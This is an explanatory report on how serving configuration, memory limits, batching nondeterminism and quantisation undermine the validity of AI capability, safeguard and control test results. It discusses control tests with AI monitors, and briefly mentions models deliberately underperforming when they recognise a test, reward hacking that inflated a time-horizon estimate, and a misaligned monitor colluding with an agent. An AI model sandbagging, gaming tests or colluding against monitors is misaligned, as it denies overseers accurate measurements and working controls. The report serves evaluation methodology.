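# How runtime identity and execution environment affect the validity of AI safety and control tests

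## What a test result is a claim about

AI developers, government institutes and independent evaluators test large language models to find out what the models can do, how they tend to behave, and whether the protections around them hold. The results inform decisions about release, regulation and use. Each test runs on a particular system, on particular machines, on a particular day, but people usually state the result as a claim about a model name, as in "model M refuses these requests" or "model M cannot do this". That claim can be wrong if a different system answered, the test machines differed from what the testers assumed, or the name now refers to something else. Methods for guarding against these errors are still new. In early 2026 the US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible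 AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent, model M, work on its code. A second model monitors the agent, reading each action it proposes and blocking the dangerous ones. Testers plant 200 bad actions and the monitor catches them all, so the company concludes that model M is safe to use under this monitor. A month later, the vendor still sells model M under the same name but has replaced the software that runs it. What can the company still conclude from its test?

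The company can conclude that one system, as it was set up that day, let none of 200 bad actions through, and nothing the vendor does later can make that false. The system's true miss rate that day is still uncertain, since zero misses in 200 is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5% at 95% confidence. Planting 2,000 actions instead would reduce that uncertainty, but not the uncertainty that arose when the vendor changed the software.

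### The basic terms

A *test claim* is a statement about an AI system based on a test result. A *safety test* examines what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. A *control test* checks whether the measures around a model (monitors, permissions, isolation from other machines) would work even if the model did not cooperate.

The *configuration* is everything that can affect the tested behaviour: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's words), the settings, the safeguards, the tools and the serving software. *Runtime identity* means which configuration actually produced the outputs, as opposed to the name the tester requested. The *execution environment* is the set of machines, containers, network connections, files and software versions in which the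 tested system acts. The *harness* is the software between the model and its environment that gives the model its prompts, tools and memory and runs it through a task.

Configuration and environment can seem hard to separate when an agent uses tools. If the harness offers the agent a web browser, the browser is part of the configuration, but whether it can reach the internet from the test machine is part of the environment, and a tester can get one right and the other wrong.

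The word "model" can mean one version of a model or many, even in formal documents. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a set of commitments for what the European Commission describes as the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Its glossary allows for many versions of the same model, with different fine-tuning, tools or safety measures. "Model" generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk when the subject is risk assessment, but a single version when models are being compared. Because the same word has both meanings, a result about one version can be presented as a result about all of them.

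### Why a control claim has more to identify

A claim that model M can solve some problem is about M and the set-up that let it attempt it. A control claim is about at least the agent, the monitor, the permissions and the isolation, each of which can change.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a control test in which a human red team, playing the attacker, controls every model the designers do not trust and tries to cause violations that get past the protections. The designers have to justify which models they trust and what each side may use. If a company later swaps its monitor for a cheaper one, the old catch rate describes a monitor that is no longer in use. Giving the agent a new permission lets it take actions that the monitor never faced in the test.

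Changing the agent also matters, though less obviously. The red team stood in for the agent, so the result depends little on how the tested agent behaved. But it does depend on the agent being no better at attacking than the red team was, which may not be true of a more capable model under the same name. A misaligned monitor model could also collude with the agent by helping it undermine the protections. An update to both models can therefore affect the reasons for trusting the monitor as well as its accuracy.

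Real arrangements have more than four parts. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want operators to check that monitors, logging, lists of permitted network destinations, shutdown mechanisms and other containment layers work before restarting agents. Different teams may well maintain these parts. As an illustration, if each of four parts had an independent one-in-ten chance of changing in a given month, the whole arrangement would have about a 66% chance of staying unchanged that month.

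The property under test must also be specified. The same agencies define a control incident by the agent's significant "uninstructed" actions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that if an outsider plants text that the agent reads and obeys, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed. A control test built strictly around their definition would not test for such actions, so a reader would be wrong to assume that "the controls hold" covers them.

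### Bound and unbound claims

In ordinary software security, it is usually clear which system a finding concerns, because a vulnerability notice lists the affected versions and a version does not change after release. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that hosted AI services lack this property, and they define precisely what is missing.

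Write I for the set of identifiers (model names, version strings and so on) and S for the set of configurations that matter to some class of claims. A *resolution* is a mapping

r : I → S ∪ {⊥}

which takes an identifier i to the configuration r(i) that a person reaches by using it. The sign ⊥ stands for "nothing", since some identifiers lead nowhere. On a hosted service the outcome can also vary with the time, the user, the region or the account tier, so Ristea and Mavroudis write r(i; c) for what i leads to in circumstances c. The *context* C collects all the circumstances in which somebody wants to rely on the claim.

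The resolution is *stable* for i over C, written stable(r, i, C), if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every c in C. Stability therefore depends on r, i and C together. A name may be stable over an afternoon but not over a year, or for one customer but not across two regions. Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, has identifiers that differ in stability. A commit hash is computed from the content, so it always leads to the same content. A tag does so as long as nobody moves it, and a branch name follows the newest work by design. All three are fine to use as long as people know which kind they are citing.

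A claim about the system identified by i, for use in context C, is *bound* if stable(r, i, C) holds and r(i) ≠ ⊥. Otherwise it is *unbound*. The second condition is needed because an identifier can be stable without resolving to anything. For example, the name of a model that the vendor has withdrawn always resolves to nothing, so it is stable in the formal sense, but no one can use it to recover what the testers examined.

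In the example, the identifier is "model M" and the context is the month since the test. If the new serving software makes a relevant difference, "M" referred to one configuration on the test day and refers to another now, so the company's claim is unbound over the month. The company could make the claim bound by narrowing the context to the test day, but the claim would then cover none of the days on which the company wants to use the agent.

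Every claim that a system has some property P contains two assertions:

1. Some configuration went through the test and showed P.
2. The identifier still leads to that configuration, throughout the context in which people will use the claim.

A claim can be bound to a specific model and still be false, as when a vendor publishes a file hash that identifies the weights exactly but runs the test badly. A well-run test can also produce a claim that was true of the model tested, but if the model's name has since been given to a different model, nobody can now find the one the claim described.

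If another team repeats the monitor test and the monitor catches 180 of 200, outsiders can't tell whether the first result was wrong, the second team did something differently, or the system changed. A stable reference to the system rules out the last explanation, and the two teams can settle the other two by comparing notes. Ristea and Mavroudis concluded from a survey of OpenAI's backend identifier that even dated model versions are not stable references. Two remedies in development are the sealed evidence manifest, a signed record of what the testers examined, and attestation, a hardware-backed statement of which software is running.

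Ristea and Mavroudis go further and hold that a claim without a stable reference over its intended context "is not sound". That seems too strict as a rule about evidence. A conclusion about one configuration can also apply to another if there is good reason to think that they do not differ in the relevant respect. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* permits a similar inference. A provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it foresees no materially different risk scenario, if the new model scores no higher on relevant light benchmarks (within a negligible margin), and if no known difference would materially raise the risk. But the provider must also have enough visibility into the reference model's architecture, capabilities and safety measures. Nobody can argue that a difference is harmless without knowing what it is, so the provider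 still needs to identify the tested system.

### Reproducible, internally valid, externally valid

The same Code asks that model evaluations have three qualities.

*Reproducibility* is the ability to get consistent results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions. If one laboratory reports that a model refused 95 of 100 harmful requests, and a second sends the same requests under the same conditions and counts 70 refusals, the second laboratory has not reproduced the result.

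*Internal validity* means that the result is accurate within the test setting and free of flaws in method. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. For GPT-5.4, the first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a system earns credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

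*External validity* concerns whether the result predicts behaviour outside the test. In its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, gives the example of a model meant for a customer-facing application. Evaluators should approximate the prompts, style of interaction and difficulty of real use. A high score on contrived puzzles may be accurate, but the model may still serve customers poorly.

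A test can have one of these qualities and lack another. A bug in a scoring program may produce the same wrong number every time, which makes the result reproducible but internally invalid. Runtime identity affects all of these qualities, at different points. If a different model answered part of the test without the tester's knowledge, the test itself was flawed. If the vendor changed the model afterwards, the original run may have been sound, and the problem arises when someone tries to repeat it or rely on it.

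### What the claim requires of the set-up

Whether a set-up is the right one depends on what the testers want to claim. In its playbook OpenAI separates three kinds of claim.

A *capability* claim states that a system can complete a type of task when the set-up draws out its strongest credible performance. Evaluators should give the system the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose, and report why these are a fair proxy for the capability.

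A *safeguard* claim states that protections withstand misuse or attack, so testers put their effort into the attack. If the claim concerns expert misuse, they need to use the strongest credible expert strategy under a stated budget, including any special harness an expert would build. Weaker attempts support only the narrower claim that the protections resist simpler prompting. Too generous a budget can make the problem look more likely or severe than it is.

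A *comparison* is a claim that one system outperforms another. To test it, evaluators hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either a shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. When METR expanded its task suite and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and re-evaluated models with the new setup, so that differences in scores would reflect the models rather than the change in tasks or software.

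These demands conflict, because a harness that is identical for every system may suit some of them badly and understate what they can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore distinguishes two kinds of comparability. Evaluators should always judge outputs by the same criteria, but how strictly they standardise the prompts and settings that generate those outputs depends on what they want to learn.

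OpenAI's list omits two kinds of claims that matter for this report. OpenAI says it left out claims about propensity, meaning what a model tends to do unprompted or under pressure, because the effect of harness choices on such tests needs more work. The list also has no separate category for control claims. These are most similar to safeguard claims, except that the adversary is the model itself.

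### The direction of error

In a dangerous-capability test, underestimating a model's capability is more worrying than overestimating it. These tests are typically used to check whether a model falls short of some level at which it would become dangerous, so anything that lowers the measured capability makes the result falsely reassuring.

Let k be the capability the model would show under the strongest credible set-up, m its measured score, and T the danger level. Suppose the test's only faults are ones that hold the model back, so that m ≤ k. If m ≥ T, the model has reached the danger level. If m < T, the testers can conclude very little unless they can also show that m is close to k.

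A test can underestimate a model's capability for many reasons. The harness may lack a tool, a required file may be missing, or the budget may run out while performance is still improving. The model may refuse, or deliberately underperform because it recognises a test. The service may also substitute a weaker model without notice. The Code therefore calls for enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that might artificially lower capability estimates, and for access to the model versions with the fewest safety measures. If scores are still rising at the largest feasible budget, OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe the result as a lower bound.

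Other faults, such as reward hacking and contamination, raise the score. In contamination, the test's answers were in the training data or the model could access them during the test. These faults can make m greater than k and cause a false alarm. False alarms have drawbacks, but a developer who investigates one will probably discover the mistake, while a developer who has been falsely reassured has no particular reason to look.

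A test of safeguards or control can make a system look safer than it is if the attack is weak, a protection is stronger in the test than in use, or the agent has tighter permissions than it will have when deployed. The same test condition can therefore invalidate one claim and be essential to another. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous answers hides what the model knows during a capability test, but it has to stay on during a safeguard test because it is part of what the testers are examining.

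### Which differences matter

A difference between two runs matters only if it can change the tested property. No two runs are identical, so if every difference invalidated a result, no result would be valid. In Ristea and Mavroudis's account, a configuration includes whatever may materially affect the evaluated behaviour, and a reference fails when one identifier leads to "materially different" configurations. Similarly, under the Code, sufficient grounds for providers to update their risk reports include material changes through further training, additional tools or more computing power at the time of use, as well as developments that undermine the external validity of earlier tests.

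It is hard to know in advance which changes are material. That is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the claim. Suppose the vendor's new serving software in the opening example cuts off very long inputs. This doesn't affect a test of whether model M can answer short chemistry questions. But if the monitor runs on the same service, it now reads only the beginning of a long action, so the company's result of 200 out of 200 no longer covers long actions whose dangerous part comes at the end.

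## Terminal-Bench under different memory limits

The test machine can affect whether an agent succeeds at a task, though it has no effect on whether a model answers a written question correctly. The agent installs software, compiles programs and runs them on a machine that the testers provide, and a program that needs more memory than the machine has will fail however well the agent wrote it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured this effect in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) by giving one Claude model the same tasks through the same harness under six resource settings. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher under the most generous setting than under the strictest.

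The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 problems that an agent solves by typing commands into a terminal. Each task has a written instruction, a prepared software environment, a reference solution, a grading program that checks the result after the agent stops, and a budget of processor cores, memory and time. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that task contributors based these budgets on their own resource use, and that some budgets were too tight.

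Anthropic discovered the effect of memory limits by accident, when its Terminal-Bench scores did not match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of its tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The discrepancy came from how its system enforced the memory limits.

### Guaranteed memory and the kill limit

A container is an isolated environment with its own files and its own share of a machine's resources. Many containers can run on one machine. Kubernetes, the system Anthropic used to manage containers, has two memory settings for each one. The *request* is the amount Kubernetes reserves for the container, and the *limit* is the most the container may use. A container can use more than its request, up to its limit, if the machine has memory to spare.

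Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* explains that a program runs more slowly when it reaches its container's processor limit. If the container exceeds its memory limit, the operating system may kill a process inside it.

Suppose a task specifies 4 GB of memory, and the agent needs 3 GB except during two seconds of compiling, when it needs 4.5 GB. If the request and the limit are both 4 GB, those two seconds can end the run. With a 4 GB request and a 12 GB limit, the run continues as long as the machine has enough free memory.

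Anthropic's cluster had used each task's figure as both the memory request and the limit, which left no room for spikes. An operator can easily do this without noticing, because Kubernetes normally copies the limit as the request when only a limit is set. The public leaderboard ran on another provider's software, which let containers temporarily exceed their allocation without killing them. Two testers could therefore follow the same published specification and still give the agent different amounts of usable memory.

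### What changed across the six settings

Anthropic's settings ranged from strict enforcement of the specified resources (1x) to no cap at all. The main results were as follows.

| Resource setting | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | (baseline) |
| 3x | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

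Errors fell significantly between 1x and 3x (p < 0.001), meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. The success rate did not change significantly over the same range (p = 0.40), but it rose by 6 points from 1x to no cap, which was significant (p < 0.01).

From 1x to no cap, errors fell by 5.3 points and success rose by 6, but the results at 3x show that preventing crashes does not explain the whole gain. From 1x to 3x, errors fell by 3.7 points and success rose by only about 2, if it rose at all. Anthropic found that most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agent was not on its way to a correct solution when it ran out of memory. From 3x to no cap, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. Even if every run rescued in this second step had succeeded, more than 2 points of the gain would remain unexplained.

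Anthropic's explanation is that generous resources let the agent use approaches that can't work under a tight limit, such as installing large packages, starting resource-heavy subprocesses and running memory-intensive test suites. Increasing memory up to about 3x makes the test more reliable, and increasing it further makes the test easier.

The arithmetic alone is not strong evidence for this. Anthropic gives a p-value for the whole 6-point rise but not for the unexplained 2 points, and it puts the statistical uncertainty of such scores at 1 to 2 points. The error count may also miss some memory failures. When memory runs out, the operating system typically kills one process, not necessarily the whole container, so an agent could lose an installation, continue working and produce what looks like an ordinary wrong answer. The results on individual tasks are more convincing.

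### One task, two strategies

In the task bn-fit-modify, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how a set of variables depend on one another. Some AI models start by installing the standard Python data science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch using only Python's built-in library, which needs far less memory.

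Both approaches are valid, so which one succeeds depends on the memory limit. Suppose model A always installs the packages and model B always writes its own code, and both would succeed on a normal workstation. Under a strict limit, A scores zero and B gets full marks. These scores accurately reflect how the models perform in that container, but it would be wrong to conclude that A can't fit a Bayesian network.

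Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 for defects, and the benchmark's maintainers released the repairs as version 2.1. At that release, Terminal-Bench (2026) counted eight tasks whose resource budgets were too small for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. In two of the repaired tasks, gpt2-codegolf and torch-pipeline-parallelism, the maintainers changed only the memory budget. Average pass rates across agents rose only from 15.0% to 18.3% and from 8.3% to 10.0%, respectively. This evidence is less direct than Anthropic's, but it fits Anthropic's finding that enough memory to prevent crashes does not, by itself, add many successes.

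Anthropic's experiment was a test of its own model, but the audit also provides some evidence from outside the company. Buchanan and colleagues cite work by the Chinese developer Z.ai, which repaired the environments of all 89 tasks. For example, it added a missing utility whose absence had crashed the agent and stopped one parallel build from running out of memory. Z.ai reported that these repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. The gain is close to Anthropic's 6 points, but it comes from a mixture of fixes, so it can't confirm the effect of memory specifically. Anthropic repeated its own experiment on several of its models and found an effect in the same direction each time, though its size varied. It says the trends seem to hold for other companies' models, but it has not tested this rigorously.

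### Telling the effect from noise

Anthropic also tested agents on SWE-bench, in which they fix real bugs in open-source software. On 227 problems with 10 samples each, scores rose steadily with memory and were 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline memory. Anthropic expected a smaller effect than on Terminal-Bench because these tasks use fewer resources.

Whether the 1.54-point difference could be due to chance depends on how much scores vary between runs with the same setup. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark. They ran twelve combinations of model, harness and sampling setting ten times each. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was often around 1.5 points.

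Anthropic averaged ten samples per problem, which removes much of this noise. Roughly, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 problems becomes about 2.2 points on 227, which gives the difference between two ten-run averages a standard error of about 1 point. The gain of 1.54 points is about one and a half standard errors, which is suggestive but could be luck. The steady rise across the settings makes luck somewhat less likely, but the SWE-bench result is still much weaker evidence than the Terminal-Bench result.

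Rankings have the same problem because the gaps between top entries are often smaller than the noise. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard in mid-2026, the first two entries scored 83.8% ± 1.2 and 83.1% ± 1.1, and the fourth to sixth all scored between 78.4% and 79.3%, so no entry is clearly better than the next within either group.

Margins of this size may also be too small to support a claim about general coding ability. An agent that solves a task once will probably solve it again, so five attempts at one task give less information than one attempt at each of five tasks. In the extreme case, where an agent either always or never solves each task, a score of 84% on 89 tasks has a standard error of about 3.9 points, and more attempts at the same tasks do not reduce it. Two agents tested on the same tasks share part of this error, so the gap between them is less uncertain than either score.

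More runs reduce random noise, but they don't correct for a memory limit, which shifts scores in the same direction on every run. If one company tests at 1x and another without a cap, the comparison will favour the second company even if each repeats its test a hundred times and reports a tiny margin of error. Anthropic therefore suggests treating leads of less than 3 points with scepticism unless the testers have documented and matched their configurations.

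Anthropic has also observed anecdotally that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when many people are using the service. It has not measured this effect. If the effect is real, spreading runs over several days would average it out.

### What a tight limit does to a dangerous-capability test

Anthropic's tasks were ordinary programming work, but agents that attempt dangerous tasks run in the same kind of containers. Suppose a laboratory will restrict a model if it solves at least 50 of 100 hard cyber tasks. Under strict memory limits the model solves 46, so the laboratory releases it. If the effect were the same size as in Anthropic's experiment, the model would solve 52 without the memory cap, and a user with a larger machine would have no reason to keep the cap.

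The average may also understate the problem. A gain of 6 points on 89 tasks could come from five tasks that change from never solved to always solved, while the rest stay the same. If one of those five represents the capability that worries the testers, a test under the tighter limit would miss it entirely. Anthropic's results don't show how large the effect would be on dangerous tasks. It should be larger for tasks that need heavy computation and close to zero for others. In the Terminal-Bench audit, the average pass rate on a password-cracking task rose from 75.0% to 86.7% after the maintainers increased its time and memory.

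Time limits can hide ability in the same way. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed trials on version 2.1 ended because the agent ran out of time. When they allowed up to 32 times the standard limit, most of a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 disappeared, because the slower harness could finish more of the tasks. A deadline is reasonable in a test of how quickly an agent can help a programmer, but an attacker may be able to let the agent run for much longer.

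Testers also have to decide how to count runs that the infrastructure ended. Buchanan and colleagues excluded such runs, about 27% of the trials they started from, when they analysed why agents fail. Their category was broader than Anthropic's and included login errors and interruptions at the model provider. If testers count these runs as failures, they understate the model's ability. Excluding them is harmless when crashes are random, but memory kills fall on runs that use heavy tools, so the remaining runs over-represent lighter strategies. In a control test, a run that ends before the agent has tried anything forbidden may be recorded as having no violation.

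### A floor and a ceiling

Anthropic recommends that every task specify a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. It recommends choosing the two values so that scores at each are within noise of each other, and reporting the ratio between them. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the specified memory removed about two-thirds of the infrastructure errors without significantly changing the score. Anthropic used the same settings, 1x guaranteed with a 3x limit, for the Terminal-Bench result it published with Claude Opus 4.6.

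One weakness of this rule is that "within noise" depends on how many runs the testers do. With few runs, the noise is wide and almost any ceiling passes. Testers could avoid this by deciding beforehand how large a difference they will accept, then doing enough runs to detect it.

The rule also suits comparisons between agents better than tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic describes the ceiling as a way to prevent score inflation, which makes sense for comparing agents under the same pressure. But the score at 3x was still almost 4 points below the score with no cap. A capability test should count those points, so testers should keep raising the ceiling until the score stops improving.

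Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in 2026, comes closer to this. Version 3.0 had 74 harder tasks, of which the best models solved about 34%. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), a reviewer whose company contributes to the benchmark says that agents were failing some tasks they could do because the budget did not cover the work. The Terminal-Bench team says it followed Anthropic's method, running the tasks with ample headroom and then choosing settings that did not affect the final scores. It also replaced the individual time limits with a flat eight hours.

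The team reports fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0, but gives no figures. The most capable models now rarely or never run out of time, and most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the maximum output length. The improvement can't be attributed to calibration alone, because the same release removed 8 tasks and repaired 19 others. The result is also not an independent confirmation of Anthropic's experiment, because Gian Segato both wrote Anthropic's account and ran the calibration for Terminal-Bench.

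Since the new version, any change to the agent's resources changes the first part of the benchmark's version number and requires testers to rerun the trials. A score labelled 4.0.0 therefore refers to one published set of budgets, unlike a score labelled only "Terminal-Bench". The label still doesn't identify the software that enforces those budgets, and Buchanan and colleagues found that container systems apply memory limits differently.

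## Identical prompts, different outputs: batching and numerical precision

The same model can produce different text on two runs even when testers match the memory, the harness and the prompts exactly. Some of this variation is deliberate. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) it could write next. The serving software then picks one, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. This removes the deliberate randomness, but the same prompt often still produces different text because the hardware can round its arithmetic differently from one run to the next.

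### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010

In the first line, 1004 rounds down to 1000, and the same happens when the second 4 is added. In the second line, the two fours are added first to make 8, and 1008 rounds up to 1010. Real computers keep more digits, but they have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

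A model's token probabilities come from a very large number of such sums. Graphics processors (GPUs) compute them on many cores at once, and a server usually handles several users' requests together in a *batch*. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results. In the example, a core that adds the three numbers in order gets 1000, but if one core holds the 1000 while another adds the two fours, the total is 1010.

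One user's output can depend on how many other people are using the server. If the server receives exactly the same set of requests, it produces exactly the same outputs, but a user can't see or control the other requests, so the results look random. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the calculations a model does to generate text don't normally add numbers in the unpredictable order in which cores finish, which many engineers had thought was the cause.

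### From a rounding error to a different answer

A small change in the probabilities can affect greedy decoding only when the top tokens are close. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the software chose "know". In another run on the same question, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, so it chose "have". Since the model computes each new token from all the text so far, the two outputs could then drift further apart with every token.

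Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

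Both statements are true, so the experiment shows that the text changes but doesn't show that its quality does. The effect on a test score depends on how often a different text leads to a different grade.

### How much test scores move

Yuan and colleagues measured this with four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, on five mathematics and programming benchmarks. They ran each model at temperature zero in twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They also compared the number formats BF16, FP16 and FP32. BF16, a common choice for running models, keeps between two and three decimal digits, so it is about as precise as the machine in the example above. FP16 is somewhat more precise, and FP32 keeps about seven digits.

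The effect was largest on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, varied across the twelve set-ups as follows.

| Number format | Standard deviation of accuracy | Standard deviation of answer length |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 |

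These are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst set-ups was larger. With four GPUs of one type, changing only the batch size gave three scores with a standard deviation of 13.47 points, which means the highest and lowest differed by at least seven of the 30 problems.

AIME'24 is an extreme case, though, because a single problem is worth 3.3 points. On 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for all four models, even though most answers differed somewhere in their text. Many wording changes don't affect the final answer, and changes from right to wrong partly cancel those from wrong to right. Models that answer without long reasoning also varied less on AIME'24, by under 2 points, probably because small errors have less opportunity to build up in a short answer.

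Yuan and colleagues also found that token probabilities varied somewhat more with small batches and on one of the GPU types, but the spread in accuracy showed no clear trend. A rounding error can make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, whereas a tight memory limit can only hurt an agent's performance. Testers therefore have no reason to add a few points to correct for batch size, but they can remove much of the noise by averaging.

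### Software that removes the variation

A *kernel* is a program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU. A *batch-invariant* kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Batch-invariant software is slower because fixing the order of the sums rules out some of the faster ways to divide the work. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software.

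Two widely used open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer such a mode, but operators have to switch it on. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists it as disabled by default. In late 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described the feature as a beta and warned that it may reduce performance. vLLM's mode at first required recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs but now also works on older NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware. Its developers list the models they have tested it on.

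The speed penalty may also be shrinking. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while the paper's own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. That system lets the server keep many of its fast kernels and fixes only the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel. Most fast kernels give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape, so *CoRun* (2026) uses scheduling and padding to control the shape. Both sets of results come from the systems' own developers.

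A deterministic mode needs testing. Yang, In and Zhang found in *Batch-invariance* (2025), a student report, that none of the small models they tried was batch-invariant on their machines under vLLM's first version of such a mode. They didn't try the model that vLLM's developers had used, so their result doesn't contradict the original claim, but it shows that turning the mode on didn't guarantee batch invariance. Batch-invariant kernels can also give different results on different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes a method for producing bit-identical results across GPU types. Until such methods are common, anyone who checks a provider's outputs by rerunning them on other hardware has to allow for small numerical differences.

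### Whether batching changes refusals

A safety test often reduces each answer to a label, such as "refused" or "complied". The label can change if the model gives nearly equal probability to starting a refusal and starting to help. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested for this by giving small open models the same prompts at temperature zero under different batch conditions.

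In a first experiment with three models, 0.51% of the safety labels changed under automatic scoring, compared with 0.14% of the labels on ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. In the rest, the model had typically worded its refusal differently and the scoring program had failed to recognise it. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

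In a larger experiment with 15 models, labels changed at rates from zero to 2.39%, and safety labels were no more likely to change than the others. More labels changed from compliance to refusal (159) than from refusal to compliance (81). These figures come from automatic scoring, so the true rates may be lower. Kadadekar also reran 55 suspect cases on one server. With standard vLLM, 22 labels changed again, and with batch-invariant kernels none did, which is good evidence that the order of the sums caused those changes.

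The evidence covers only small models, and a single person reviewed the cases. If the rates are similar for larger models, batching will hardly affect a claim like "model M refuses 95% of these requests". It matters more for a claim that a system never fails. In the opening example, the monitor caught all 200 planted actions. If its verdict on one of them was nearly a tie, it might block that action when the server is quiet and allow it when the server is busy.

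Randomness from the temperature setting is a much larger source of variation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared the labels that 876 prompts received under different random seeds and temperatures. More than half of the prompts got the same label every time, but 14.3% fell below the study's threshold for stability. The label flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 5.1% at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature one. Even the 5.1% rate is far above Kadadekar's 0.16%. Part of this gap may come from scoring, since another language model assigned the labels, and Kadadekar's review shows how often automatic labels change when the behaviour doesn't.

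A language model used as a grader can add noise to a test. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that such tests rely on the assumption that the grader's output depends only on the prompt and the settings. If the grader runs on a shared server, it can give the same answer a different grade on another day.

### Quantisation changes the model itself

Unlike the run-to-run variation in the sums above, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, *quantisation* changes the weights themselves. To save memory and run the model more cheaply, an operator stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for sixteen bits, so each weight is rounded to a much coarser scale. The rounding happens once, before anyone sends a prompt, and every answer comes from the rounded weights. The result is a slightly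 different model, often under the same name, and companies that host the same open model may quantise it differently.

Operators often check a quantised model's quality, but a good result doesn't show that its refusals have survived. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, ran the same quality and safety tests on 51 combinations of model and number format, covering six open models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by 12 to 68 points.

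After compression with GPTQ, a common 4-bit method, Llama 3.2 1B scored 8.5 points higher on a measure of text quality, but its refusal rate fell by 68 points. The 3-billion-parameter version's quality score did not change, but its refusal rate fell by 21 points. An operator who checked only quality would have missed the drop in refusals and approved both models.

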